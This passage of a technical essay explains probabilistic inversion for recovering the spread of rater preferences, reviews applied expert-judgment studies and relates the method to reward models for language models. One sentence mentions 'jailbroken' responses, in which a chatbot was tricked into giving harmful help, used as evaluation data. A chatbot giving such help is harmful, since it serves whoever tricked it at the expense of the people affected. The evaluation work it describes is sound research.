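The weight concentrates on a few samples because the number of possible rankings grows with the number of items much faster than any practical sample size. Suppose a moderately united group has a typical ranking, and other rankings become half as common with each pair they reverse. Two thirds of raters then agree on the order of any two neighbouring items, and nearly all agree on items far apart. The table shows the approximate effective sample size of 100,000 uniform samples after reweighting to this group's preference shares.

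| Items | Shares to match | Possible rankings | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 720 | 12,700 |
| 8 | 28 | 40,320 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 45 | 3.6 million | 200 |
| 15 | 105 | 1.3 trillion | A handful at most |

With 15 items, almost no random rankings resemble those of the real raters. The few samples that come close get almost all the weight, and they cannot satisfy all 105 shares. The algorithm will then report a conflict even though the shares are feasible. Reaching an effective sample size of 1,000 would take about 750 million samples. The problem is worst when raters agree, since a group with no common ranking already resembles the starting distribution.

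Analysts can work around this by drawing samples near the rankings that raters gave and correcting the starting weights to compensate. An older program, PREJUDICE, works backwards from the targets to find missing samples, but Du and colleagues consider that it needs too much computation or is too difficult for general use. Calculating utilities from a few attributes also helps by reducing the number of dimensions, but it adds an assumption that needs testing.

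The number of responses per prompt is manageable for a reward model, since even InstructGPT's longest rankings would give only 36 shares. An analyst could run an inversion for each prompt if enough raters had ranked the same responses. But the weights would apply only to those responses, and a reward model has to score text that no rater has seen.

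## What the recovered distribution does and does not tell you

Probabilistic inversion gives the analyst a distribution of utilities, with means, standard deviations and correlations. Some of these numbers come from the raters' answers and some only from the starting distribution. When each item has its own utility, rather than one calculated from attributes, the analyst can work out which is which from the method's definitions alone.

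### The size of a preference comes from the starting distribution

IPF and PARFUM adjust a sample's weight according to the preferences it implies, which depend only on the order of its utilities. For example, two samples representing diners who both rank the soups lentil, chicken, fish always end up with the same weight, even if one diner finds lentil barely better than chicken and the other finds it far better. Reweighting changes how common each ranking is, but does not change the starting distribution of utilities within a ranking. Neslo's exact solution for two items has this form. If a share $\alpha$ of raters prefer item 1, the density is $2\alpha$ wherever item 1 has the higher utility and $2(1-\alpha)$ everywhere else.

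Suppose every real diner ranks the soups lentil, chicken, fish. An analyst who uses the usual uniform start gets mean utilities of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25, the averages of three uniform random numbers after sorting. A second analyst might start with the cubes of uniform numbers, on the view that people value most soups very little. Cubing doesn't change the order of the utilities, so both analysts get the same weights and the same perfect fit. But the second analyst's means are 0.50, 0.20 and 0.05, so lentil's lead over chicken is twice chicken's lead over fish, while the first analyst's two leads are equal. A utility scale is supposed to measure such ratios, but asking more diners to compare the soups would not show which analyst is right.

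Extra assumptions about the utilities also change the result. Many choice models assume that the utilities of different items are independent. Neslo added this requirement to the two-item problem and solved it numerically. For a share of 80%, the means were about 0.66 and 0.36 (the exact values are 0.65 and 0.35), compared with 0.60 and 0.40 from inversion without the requirement. Neslo argues against assuming independence because it moves the solution further from the starting distribution than the shares require.

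### Mean utilities follow the Borda count

With independent uniform starting utilities, the means have a simple formula. Sorted uniform numbers are evenly spaced on average, so an item that beats $b$ of the other $n-1$ items in a rater's ranking has an average utility of $(b+1)/(n+1)$. The average of $b$ over all raters is the sum of the item's preference shares, so

$$E[U_i] = \frac{1+\sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij}}{n+1}$$

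The formula holds for any reweighting that depends only on the order of the utilities and matches every share exactly. IPF and PARFUM therefore give the same means, apart from sampling error, whenever both match the shares exactly.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer item 1 to item 2, 70% prefer item 1 to item 3, and 55% prefer item 2 to item 3. Item 1's mean is (1 + 0.6 + 0.7)/4, or 0.575. Items 2 and 3 have means of 0.4875 and 0.4375.

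Neslo's simulations agree with the formula. For shares of 80%, 54% and 31% on the same three pairs, the formula gives means of 0.585, 0.3775 and 0.5375, and Neslo obtained 0.59, 0.38 and 0.54 from 100,000 samples. Neslo found no closed-form solution for the whole distribution with more than two items, but an analyst can calculate the means by hand.

The means therefore rank items by Borda count, as Bradley-Terry does when raters compare every pair equally often. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves the Bradley-Terry result for unlimited data. The result holds because the best fit reproduces each item's average share. An item with a higher score has a higher predicted share against every opponent, so its average share is also higher.

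On balanced data, inversion adds a spread and correlations but ranks the items in the same order as Bradley-Terry. In the earlier example, Bradley-Terry put chicken first although most diners preferred lentil. Inversion reproduces the 55% majority for lentil exactly, but its mean is still higher for chicken (0.56) than for lentil (0.53).

The two methods can differ when raters compare some pairs more often than others, because this affects the Bradley-Terry ranking but not the means from inversion, which depend only on the shares. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in direct preference optimization, which also ranks responses by a Borda count weighted by how often each alternative appears. They estimated utilities for the answer options in 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Showing some options more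 often than others could change the ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136.

Even with balanced data, the item with the highest recovered mean may not have the highest average utility. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equal groups of readers who use the same utility scale. The first group values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values them at 0, 1 and 4. The third values the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, and medium ones have an average of 1. But if readers choose the summary they value more, two thirds prefer medium to long and two thirds prefer medium to short. Inversion would give medium summaries the highest mean, 0.58 against 0.46 for the others, because the third group's mild preference counts as much as the strong preferences of the other two.

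### Some of the correlation is built in

The recovered correlations need care as well. For two items, Neslo derives the correlation between their utilities as

$$\frac{(2\alpha-1)^2}{2+4\alpha(1-\alpha)}$$

In the recovered distribution, the correlation between the two items' utilities is 0 when the raters are evenly split, 0.14 when 80% prefer the same item, and 0.5 when all of them do. But a single preference share is not evidence of whether raters who value one item highly also value the other highly. The correlation appears because the scale runs from 0 to 1. If everyone places item 1 above item 2, anyone who gives item 2 a utility of 0.9 must give item 1 a utility above 0.9.

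For a prompt with only two responses, every number in the recovered distribution is a function of one preference share, so inversion adds no information beyond that share and the starting distribution.

### Paired comparisons do not fix the mixture

With three or more items, the recovered distribution also shows how common each ranking is. But as the bus example showed, quite different mixtures of rankings can produce the same preference shares. The table compares two groups of raters whose utilities are uniform within each ranking.

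| | All six rankings equally common | Half rank the items 1, 2, 3 and half 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference share for every pair | 50% | 50% |
| Mean utility of every item | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Raters who rank item 2 first | 33% | 0% |
| Correlation between the utilities of items 1 and 3 | 0 | −0.5 |

The starting distribution already matches the 50% shares, so IPF returns the first group's distribution even if the raters belong to the second group. A recovered correlation near zero is therefore not evidence that raters' tastes for the two items are unrelated.

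Uneven shares also allow a wide range of mixtures. For the earlier shares of 60%, 70% and 55%, the next table gives the percentage of raters who rank each item first in the IPF solution, and the lowest and highest percentages possible in any mixture with those shares.

| Item | Mean utility | First choice in the IPF solution | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.575 | 49.0% | 30% to 60% |
| 2 | 0.4875 | 30.5% | 10% to 40% |
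| 3 | 0.4375 | 20.5% | 0% to 30% |

All these mixtures have the same mean utilities under a uniform start, but item 3 could be the favourite of nearly a third of the raters or of none. Collecting more paired comparisons of the same kind would not narrow the ranges, because they already assume the shares are exact.

### Asking about three items at once

For three items, one more question is enough. If the analyst also asks raters for their favourite of the three, simple subtraction gives the whole distribution of rankings. For example,

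$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ 3) = P(2 \succ 3) - P(2 \text{ is first})$$

because anyone who prefers item 2 to item 3 either ranks item 2 first or ranks the items 1, 2, 3. In the example above, if 10% of raters name item 2 as their favourite, then 45% rank the items 1, 2, 3. An analyst who wants to know only about certain types of rater may need fewer questions. For three alternatives, *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments* (2026) works out the unique smallest set of pairs and triples to offer in each case where an answer is possible.

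*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about triples for language models. It assumes that a rater's utility is a weighted sum of known attributes of a response. If half the raters have one set of weights and half have exactly the opposite weights, every pair splits 50-50 whatever the weights are. So if each rater compares only one pair, even data from infinitely many raters can't distinguish a group divided over length from one divided over formality. If each rater instead chooses the best of three responses, a theorem from econometrics shows that the data determine the distribution of weights, provided the attributes vary enough.

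*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis et al., 2025) proves a related result for Thurstone's model with normal utilities. Infinitely many combinations of means and correlations produce the same shares for every pair, but only one produces the same best-of-three choices. The paper also tests how well models can predict a user's choice between two items from that user's ranking of four others. On simulated users whose utilities had equal means and strong correlations, a model trained on best-of-three choices was right 79% of the time, while the same model trained on pairs did no better than chance (50%).

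The gains on real data were much smaller. In a set of sushi rankings where everyone ranked every item, training on triples gave 68% accuracy, compared with 66% for the Bradley-Terry model's extension to larger choices, which does not model correlations. On films and jokes, the two were within about a percentage point of each other. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues attribute the small gains to some items in these sets being much more popular than others. The correlations were more useful for choosing a menu. For the best menu of two kinds of sushi, the model without correlations selected two kinds of tuna. The model trained on triples selected one kind of tuna and sea urchin, which divides people but appeals to those who care less for tuna, so more people found their favourite on the menu.

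Both theorems depend on the assumed form of the utilities. Without such an assumption, even choices among three items may not identify the distribution of rankings. *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data* (2014) gives an example with four items, in which half the raters rank them A, B, C, D and half B, A, D, C. Every choice among three of the items would have the same probabilities if half had ranked them A, B, D, C and half B, A, C, D. The two populations differ only in whether the raters who prefer A to B also prefer C to D, and no triple contains all four items. For a mixture of two Bradley-Terry groups, choices among three items identify the groups' scores if the groups are equally large, but not for arbitrary group sizes, according to *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits* (2020).

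### Linking answers from the same rater

In the four-item example, the analyst could settle this by asking each rater about both pairs and recording who gave which answers. The same approach distinguishes the two groups with 50% shares. Among raters who prefer item 1 to item 2, a third also prefer item 2 to item 3 if all six rankings are equally common, and all do if there are two opposed camps.

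Risk analysts often have this information already, because each expert usually judges every pair, but reward-model developers would have to keep the raters' identities to get it. Keeping them would also let developers choose how much weight to give each rater. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that, for rewards that are linear in known attributes, weighting individual raters' labels can recover any weighted average of their preferences. With anonymous labels, developers can get at most one result, whichever questions they choose.

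Repeated questions also show how much of the disagreement is lasting. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, code each answer as +1 or −1 and define persistent disagreement, $\tau$, as the variance between raters in their average answer. They prove that

$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

where $D_{\text{different}}$ is the chance that two raters give different answers and $D_{\text{same}}$ is the chance that one rater gives different answers on two occasions. If two raters disagree 48% of the time and a rater contradicts her own earlier answer 20% of the time, 28 of the 48 percentage points come from lasting differences. The proof assumes that a rater's second answer does not depend on the first. Raters who remember what they said last time will make lasting disagreement look larger than it is.

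Asking raters to repeat a comparison cannot distinguish a rater who has no preference from one who has a preference but reports it at random, because both will contradict themselves half the time. Saravanan and colleagues show that the two can be distinguished if raters are allowed to abstain or declare a tie. They tested their results only on simulated data.

### Measuring strength

Even a long ranking doesn't show how much better one item is than another. Repeated answers to the same question might, if people make more mistakes when two items are close in value. Under that assumption, a diner who picks lentil soup 95 times out of 100 has a stronger preference than one who picks it 60 times. Shirali and colleagues rely on an assumption of this kind. They prove that anonymous comparisons are not enough to determine how much the gap in value between two responses varies across raters, and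 then estimate that variance from pairs of answers by the same person. However, the answers of a careless rater with strong preferences look the same as those of a careful rater with mild ones.

Asking for ratings is more direct. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ordinary least-squares regression on raters' utilities recovers the average utility of each item, even when raters differ in ways that the model's inputs don't capture. But the ratings have to be on a common scale, and some people rarely give top marks. Developers have also asked raters how strongly they prefer one response to another. According to *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the HelpSteer2-Preference project tried training reward models by giving strong preferences more weight or requiring a larger gap between the two responses' scores. These models still produce one score per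 response, so they don't recover how the strength of preference varies among raters.

Analysts can also calculate utilities from attributes of the items, such as a soup's price and saltiness. Each rater then has a few weights that must account for all of that rater's comparisons, so the utilities can no longer be just any values in the right order. The sizes of the utilities depend on the formula as well as on the starting distribution of the weights, but analysts can test the formula on rankings left out of the fit.

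## Explaining utilities by attributes and testing on held-out rankings

If risk analysts calculate utilities from a few attributes, they can also extend probabilistic inversion to items that nobody has compared. They then recover a distribution of attribute weights instead of utilities.

### From attributes to new items

In the usual model, rater $s$ values item $i$ at

$$u_s(i) = \sum_j w_{s,j}\, c_{i,j}$$

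$c_{i,j}$ is item $i$'s score on attribute $j$, and this score is the same for every rater. $w_{s,j}$ is the weight that rater $s$ gives to that attribute. In most studies, each rater's weights must be positive and add up to 1. The analyst draws random sets of weights instead of random utilities, then reweights the sets with IPF or PARFUM as before.

Suppose a canteen scores its soups for healthiness and richness.

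| Soup | Healthiness | Richness |
|---|---|---|
| Lentil | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Chicken | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Tomato (new) | 0.7 | 0.6 |

A diner who gives healthiness a weight of $w$ gives richness $1-w$, and prefers lentil to chicken if $w$ is above 0.5. If 70% of diners prefer lentil, reweighting a uniform sample of $w$ puts 70% of the probability above 0.5. Anyone with $w$ below 2/3 would prefer tomato to lentil, so the model predicts that 53% of diners will, although nobody has tried the tomato soup. The average $w$ is 0.6, which gives tomato an average utility of 0.66, compared with 0.64 for lentil and 0.56 for chicken.

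The 53% still depends on the starting distribution, because one preference share doesn't show where the weights lie within the upper half. The true figure could be anything from 30% to 100%. But here more comparisons do help, since each new pair of soups has its own threshold. With enough different pairs, the shares determine the whole distribution of $w$.

The model also implies that nobody prefers a soup that is worse on both attributes. A fish soup scoring 0.5 for healthiness and 0.7 for richness could never be anyone's favourite either, even though no other soup beats it on both. This is because diners with $w$ above 1/3 prefer tomato, and the rest prefer chicken.

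Asking raters to rank whole items avoids two problems with asking them for the weights directly. First, Neslo objects that people choose between states of health, for example, and never between "mobility" and "self-care" as such. Second, weights depend on units. Kurowicka and colleagues point out that if an analyst measured the speed at which a disease spreads in weeks instead of days, every expert would have to adjust the weight to match. The analyst can also hold back some of the rankings to test the model.

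### Five levels of validation

Neslo distinguishes five questions that an analyst can put to such a model.

1. Are the raters' answers logically compatible with it?
2. Could any distribution of utilities reproduce the answers, whether or not the attributes explain them?
3. Does the fitted model reproduce the answers used to fit it?
4. Does a model fitted to some of the answers predict the others?
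5. Does it predict how new raters will rank new items?

A reward model faces the fifth test every time it scores a response for a user. Four applied studies of probabilistic inversion have tried some or all of these tests.

| Study | Raters | Items | Attributes | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats to coastal ecosystems | 64 | 30 | 5 | Rank the five greatest and five smallest threats |
| Animal-borne diseases | 11 | 30 | 9 | Rank overlapping groups of up to seven |
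| States of health | 19 | 17 | 6 | Rank overlapping groups of five |
| Foods containing nanomaterials | 21 | 26 | 10 | Rank the five safest and five riskiest |

### Fitting the rankings

The study of coastal threats, *Modeling Stakeholder Preferences with Probabilistic Inversion* (Neslo, Micheli and colleagues, 2008), partly failed the first test because experts gave 22% of first places to threats that another threat dominates on every attribute. Two experts put increased sediment first. No other threat dominates it, but like the fish soup, it cannot come first under any set of weights. The algorithm has to assign these first places to other threats. Rising sea temperature, which 34% of the experts put first, received 44% of first places in the fit to the top four places.

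A logit model would have handled these answers because it gives every item some chance of being chosen. Probabilistic inversion treats each imaginary rater as perfectly consistent, so a real rater's lapse of attention can only appear as unusual weights or a poor fit.

Neslo ran the second test on two of the studies by giving each item its own free utility. For the 13 raters of health states who never reversed a repeated pair, the fitted shares accounted for 99.9% of the variation in the observed shares ($R^2$ = 0.999), and Neslo concludes that the group can be modelled as rational. But these raters could not have failed the test, because when a rater orders the repeated pairs the same way each time, the five short rankings always fit together into one ranking of all 17 states. The 13 combined rankings therefore reproduce the observed shares exactly.

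The same reasoning explains an odd result in the food study, where the free utilities reproduced all the shares only after Neslo left out the positions that just one or two experts had chosen. Each expert had ranked ten products without contradiction, so an exact solution existed, but the algorithm did not find it. Neslo used at most about a million samples, which is very few compared with the number of possible rankings of 26 products.

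Using the attribute model instead of free utilities, Neslo and Cooke report an $R^2$ of 0.96 for the 13 consistent raters of health states and about 0.90 for all 19. These are good fits, but a distribution over thousands of sets of weights can fit many patterns. In the disease study described earlier, the fit was close for one group of rankings but not for five together. Kurowicka and colleagues had already dropped a sixth group, the mildest diseases, because the experts agreed on its order no more than they would by chance. Only one of the 11 experts ordered every repeated pair the same way both times.

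### Weights that change with the data

If the model is right, the distribution of weights is a property of the raters and should not depend on which items they ranked. In three of the studies, the distribution did depend on the items.

In the food study, the average weight of solubility was 5% when Neslo fitted the model to the safest products and 10% when he fitted it to the riskiest. The weight of particle size fell from 12% to 8%. Neslo notes that such shifts are compatible with rational preferences but not with a simple weighted sum. Pain was the most important attribute in most of the separate groups of health states, but self-care was the most important when Neslo and Cooke fitted all the groups together. In the disease study, where the weights did not have to add up to 1, the public's perception of risk had an average weight of 0.61 in one group of diseases and 0.20 in the combined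 fit. Kurowicka and colleagues suggest that severe and mild diseases may need different models. With 11 experts, some of the change could also be noise.

Even stable weights are easy to misread because they depend on how each attribute is scaled, as Neslo, Micheli and their co-workers warn. In the coastal study, resistance (the percentage of species affected) had about 60% of the average weight, and the area affected had 9%. But resistance scores ran only from 0.05 to 0.75, while area scores, on a logarithmic scale, ran from 2.3 to 15.4. Going from the lowest score to the highest changes a threat's average utility by about 0.4 for resistance and 1.2 for area.

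Correlations between weights need similar caution. If six weights add up to 1 and vary equally, their average correlation must be around −0.2, because a rater who gives more weight to one attribute has less for the others. In the health study, the correlation of −0.56 between self-care and cognitive functioning is much more negative than that, but most of the others are not.

### Predicting rankings left out of the fit

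For the coastal threats, the researchers fitted the model to the first four places and predicted how often each threat would come fifth. The table compares some of these predictions with the experts' actual rankings.

| Threat | Predicted share of fifth places | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct human impact, such as trampling | 22.8% | 16.7% |
| Invasive species | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| Nutrients causing harmful algal blooms | 0% | 8.3% |
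| Coastal engineering | 9.7% | 6.7% |
| Power and desalination plants | 4.9% | 6.7% |
| Shipwrecks | 23.3% | 3.3% |

Neslo and colleagues acknowledge the large error for shipwrecks but find that the predictions capture the general trend of the experts' preferences. Over the 17 threats in their comparison, the predictions are off by an average of 4.1 percentage points, while the average share was 5%. Simply averaging each threat's shares of third and fourth places would have been off by 3.2 points. However, the model's predictions correlate more strongly with the actual shares, at 0.60 against 0.43 for the simple average. Only about 60 experts filled in a fifth place, so each expert's choice changes a share by 1.7 points.

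The distribution of weights had two peaks for the utility of coastal engineering, which a single score would hide. The peaks may mean that the experts were split into two groups over it, but nobody checked this against the individual answers.

The model did worse on the health study. Neslo and Cooke fitted it to the positions that more than 30% of the raters had given a state, then predicted the less popular positions. They call the result "not overwhelming". Individual predictions were poor, although the averages were about right. Each held-out share came from one, two or three of the 13 raters, so there were only three averages to match. Free utilities predicted the held-out shares better than the attributes did, so any value the attributes have would be in scoring new items.

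Neslo later tried the reverse split, predicting the popular positions from the unpopular ones, and it worked better. In the food study, too, the best predictions came from fitting the positions that few experts had chosen. Neslo nevertheless preferred a split that gave worse predictions, because with it the model fitted its training data perfectly. That is the wrong choice if the purpose is prediction, since a model can easily fit a handful of popular answers closely.

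Kurowicka and colleagues fitted their model to various subsets of the 35 shares from one group of diseases. They favoured a version that used only the ten positions on which at least three experts agreed, and wrote that it performed best on all three error measures. But in their table, a version that left out only the middle position had smaller errors on all three, though it needed 30 shares. The table is also hard to interpret, because it gives errors as high as 3.6 for differences between probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. The ordering of the diseases is more reassuring, since every version put the same two at the top and the same two at the bottom.

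All these tests hold back answers from the same people about the same items, and the remaining answers partly determine the held-out ones. If 60% of raters put a health state first and 25% put it second, at most 15% can have put it third. The panels were also so small that even a perfect model's predictions could differ noticeably from the observed shares. With 13 raters and a true share of 23%, the observed share has a standard error of about 12 points.

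### New products and new experts

The food study went furthest, because its purpose was to screen products that did not yet exist. *Expert judgment based multi-criteria decision model to address uncertainties in risk assessment* (Flari, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2011) described 26 hypothetical foods by attributes such as particle size, solubility and the number of days a year on which people would eat them. Of the 53 specialists invited, 21 completed the ranking, and 15 of those judged the same product the safest.

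In May 2010, a partly different set of experts met at a workshop in York. They formed three groups, invented safe and unsafe products, and compared their ordering of these products with the model's. The best version of the model placed 9 of the 12 products correctly, compared with 6 for a model that gave all ten attributes equal weight.

Flari and colleagues describe the agreement as less than perfect but reasonably substantial. The model placed nine of the 12 products correctly, three away from the result with equal weights. With so few products, this 75% success rate is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 43% to 95%. Neslo had also fitted the model in six ways, using the safe rankings, the unsafe rankings or both, each with and without the rarer positions. The nine correct placements come from the version that did best at the workshop, so they overstate how well an analyst could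 have expected a version chosen beforehand to do.

According to Neslo, the model erred on the side of caution, sometimes marking a safe product as unsafe but never an unsafe one as safe. However, its scores for the new products were bunched together and did not reflect how safe or unsafe the experts had meant those products to be. Neslo thinks the experts had considered aspects of the products that none of the ten attributes covered.

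### Allowing for a small panel

Probabilistic inversion treats the observed shares as exact, which is a strong assumption with a dozen experts. *Expert Elicitation of Adversary Preferences Using Ordinal Judgments* (Wang and Bier, 2013) compares it with a method that does not make this assumption. The experts rank possible terrorist targets by how attractive they would be to an attacker. The attacker's utility is a weighted sum of attributes, which might include deaths, property loss and symbolic value.

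The alternative, Bayesian density estimation, starts with a prior over possible distributions of weights and updates it with the experts' rankings. Suppose all three experts surveyed rank target A above target B. Inversion estimates that 100% of the population would do the same. A prior equivalent to two more experts, one on each side, lowers the estimate to 80%, and the prior matters less as more experts answer. Wang (2013), in *Methods Development for Optimal Defense against Adaptive Adversaries*, ties the strength of the prior to how much the defender trusts their own beliefs.

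Wang also adds an attribute that the defender has not identified. This unobserved attribute accounts for whatever the listed ones cannot explain, so inversion always has a solution. Under such a model, it would no longer be impossible for experts to rank a dominated coastal threat first, because they could have cared about something that was not on the list. A large weight on the unobserved attribute would indicate that the listed ones explain little.

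Here the experts are guessing at an attacker's preferences, so the spread in the recovered distribution of weights represents the defender's uncertainty, which better intelligence could reduce. In the study of health states, the spread represents differences in what the raters value. The calculation is the same in both cases, so the analyst has to know whether the raters were reporting their own preferences or estimating someone else's.

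Wang and Bier applied their method to real attack scenarios, and Wang compared the utilities from inversion with utilities the analysts elicited directly. Such a comparison can show whether two ways of questioning experts agree, but not whether the experts are right about attackers.

### Comparisons with logit models

None of the four applied studies fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the same rankings. For a fair comparison, that model would use the same attributes but give everyone one set of weights, with logistic noise to account for disagreement. Without this comparison, we can't tell whether a distribution of weights predicts better than a single score.

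A more serious competitor to inversion is the *mixed logit* model, in which each rater has their own weights and also makes random errors. Neslo objects that users of mixed logit impose the correlations between utilities in advance, whereas inversion infers them from the data. The objection is fair for some versions of the model, but inversion also relies on its starting distribution to fill gaps in the data. Mixed logit also accounts for within-rater noise, which inversion does not.

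*Random Preference Model* (Ghaderi, Jedidi and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from Barcelona, comes closest to a direct comparison. It does not use probabilistic inversion, but its model has a similar structure. The model assigns a probability to each of a set of rankings and links every ranking to the attribute weights that would produce it. To keep the number of rankings manageable, the paper uses between 10 and 30 and keeps only the top five or seven places.

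They tested the model on 1,915 choices among digital cameras that differed in picture quality and zoom. Each choice came from one of 30 menus of three cameras. They fitted the model to the choices in 12 or 24 of the menus, predicted the choices in the remaining menus, and repeated this with 20 random splits. The benchmark was multinomial logit, the extension of Bradley-Terry to more than two options. In the table, the hit rate is the percentage of held-out choices in which the person picked the camera to which the model gave the highest probability.

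| Model | Hit rate, 12 training menus | Average error in shares | Hit rate, 24 training menus | Average error in shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random preference model, range over six versions | 46.2–61.9% | 0.208–0.227 | 49.0–63.3% | 0.185–0.211 |
| Multinomial logit | 41.5% | 0.357 | 44.3% | 0.346 |

Every version beat the logit model, the best by about 20 percentage points. The same version had the best hit rate with both training set sizes, so its lead probably isn't due to chance.

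However, the logit model's error of 0.35 looks too large for a fair baseline. A logit model with all its coefficients at zero predicts equal shares, so a well-fitted one should not do much worse than that, especially on its own training menus, but this model's error was also 0.35 on those. If the favourite in a menu gets two thirds of the choices, predicting a third for each camera gives an average error of 0.22. Favourites would need about 86% of the choices for that error to reach 0.35. Some menus also contained decoys, options designed to make one of the other cameras look better, and plain logit cannot represent their effect.

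Ghaderi and colleagues also simulated people who compare options on one attribute at a time, in an order that varies from choice to choice. Their model's advantage was smaller in this case. It had the higher held-out hit rate in 14 of 16 comparisons, by at most 13 points, and was slightly behind in the other two.

These results suggest that a distribution over rankings can predict better than a single scale when preferences are varied or depend on the menu. They do not show that it beats mixed logit, which the researchers did not test. The held-out menus were also new combinations of mostly familiar cameras, since 18 cameras filled 90 places. A reward model must score items that never appeared in training, which is harder.

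### Attribute weights in a reward model

Developers sometimes build reward models from rated qualities. HelpSteer2's raters, for example, scored each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A network can learn to predict these ratings, and a weighted sum turns them into a reward. If the same weights are used for everyone, each response still gets a single number. A distribution of weights would instead make it possible to predict the share of people who prefer one response to another, even for responses that no rater has read.

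Inversion would then not have to start over for each prompt. Comparisons from thousands of prompts would all help estimate the same few weights, and random samples can cover five weights far better than they can cover the rankings of 15 items.

One label per pair would still be a problem, because every observed share would be 0 or 100%, and soon no imaginary rater would have any weight left. The developer would have to pool similar pairs, such as those where one response is more correct and the other is shorter, and match the share for each kind of pair. Pooling assumes that a rater gives each attribute the same weight on every prompt, but someone who wants a short answer about the weather may want a long one about a contract.

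Some weights would also have to be negative. Many disagreements between raters involve length, and a positive weight on verbosity cannot describe a rater who dislikes long answers. Wang allows negative weights for attackers, and the same change would work here. But negative weights bring back the problem of opposed camps, so the developer would again need choices among three or more responses, or several answers from each rater.

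The most serious difference is in the scores. In the studies of diseases, health states and foods, every rater saw the same description of each item, so they had no reason to disagree about how lethal a disease was. But correctness and helpfulness are matters of judgement, so two raters may care equally about correctness and still prefer different responses because they disagree about which one is correct. A distribution of weights would wrongly represent this as a difference in values. A developer could test for this problem by asking each rater to score the responses on these qualities as well as choose between them, then checking whether a rater's own scores predict that rater's choices better than the average scores do.

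## Training reward models to represent disagreement

Probabilistic inversion looks for a mixture of imaginary raters whose choices match the group's preference shares. Some researchers now use neural networks for the same purpose. These networks score a response from its text, so they don't need a list of attributes or a new fit for every prompt.

### A spread of scores for each response

Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced an early method, distributional preference learning, in 2023. The reward model gives each response a distribution of utilities instead of one score. The method addresses hidden context, their term for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions they followed.

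In one version, the network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each response, and predicts that raters prefer $a$ to $b$ with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right)$$

This is Thurstone's law with the correlation set to zero. The other version outputs a histogram, with a probability for each of several evenly spaced utilities. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley-Terry as a special case of a model whose rewards are distributions.

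Choices can reveal the spread because a divisive response does unusually well against strong opponents and unusually badly against weak ones. Suppose a response has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its opponents also have a standard deviation of 1. It beats an opponent with a mean of −2 in 92% of comparisons and one with a mean of 2 in 8%. If its own standard deviation were 3, it would win 74% and 26%. Most responses in reward-model data appear in only one comparison, so the network has to learn the spread from other responses with similar text.

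The method learns a separate distribution for each response, but not a joint distribution over responses. Suppose two poems are in the same divisive style, and everyone finds one slightly better. If the means differ by 0.1 and both standard deviations are 2, the model predicts that 51% of people will prefer the better poem, when everyone does. Inversion can represent this case because each imaginary rater has a utility for both poems.

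To measure hidden context across a whole data set, Siththaranjan and colleagues use

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)+\mathrm{E}(s^2)}$$

This measure is the share of the variation in utility that comes from differences between responses. The test used a public data set in which some raters chose the more helpful response and others chose the less harmful one.

| Training data | $r^2$, mean and variance | $r^2$, histogram |
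|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both, without saying which is which | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detect the mixing, but a single value of $r^2$ is hard to interpret because 0.53 appears in the table for both mixed data and data with one objective. The experiment also mixed two sets of instructions, so it does not show that the method can detect differences in taste among people who follow the same instructions.

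Estimating the spread does not by itself improve the ranking. The researchers paired safe responses with "jailbroken" ones, in which a chatbot had been tricked into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data preferred the jailbroken response 25% of the time, while the distributional models preferred it 31% and 32% of the time. The distributional models did better only when the researchers also penalized responses with a wide spread.

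### Matching shares with several reward functions

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* comes closer to inversion, because it keeps several complete reward functions. An ensemble consists of reward functions $r_1, \dots, r_k$ with weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_k$ that add up to 1. For a prompt $x$, it predicts that the share of raters who prefer $y$ to $y'$ is

$$\hat p(x,y,y') = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j\, \mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y) > r_j(x,y')\big]$$

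where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If three functions have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and all but the one with 0.3 score A above B, the predicted share for A is 70%. The ensemble is *$\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated* if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p - p^*)^2\big] \le \varepsilon$$

where $p^*$ is the true share and the average runs over prompts and pairs of responses. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 means that predictions are typically off by about ten percentage points.

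| | Probabilistic inversion | Calibrated ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints | Preference shares for one set of items | Preference shares for pairs of responses to many prompts |
| Samples | Thousands of random sets of utilities, drawn before the fit | A few reward networks, trained during the fit |
| Weights | One per sample, set by IPF or PARFUM | One per network, set to minimize squared error |
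| Starting distribution | Usually uniform and independent | None |
| Unrated items | Only if the analyst models utilities from attributes | Any text |

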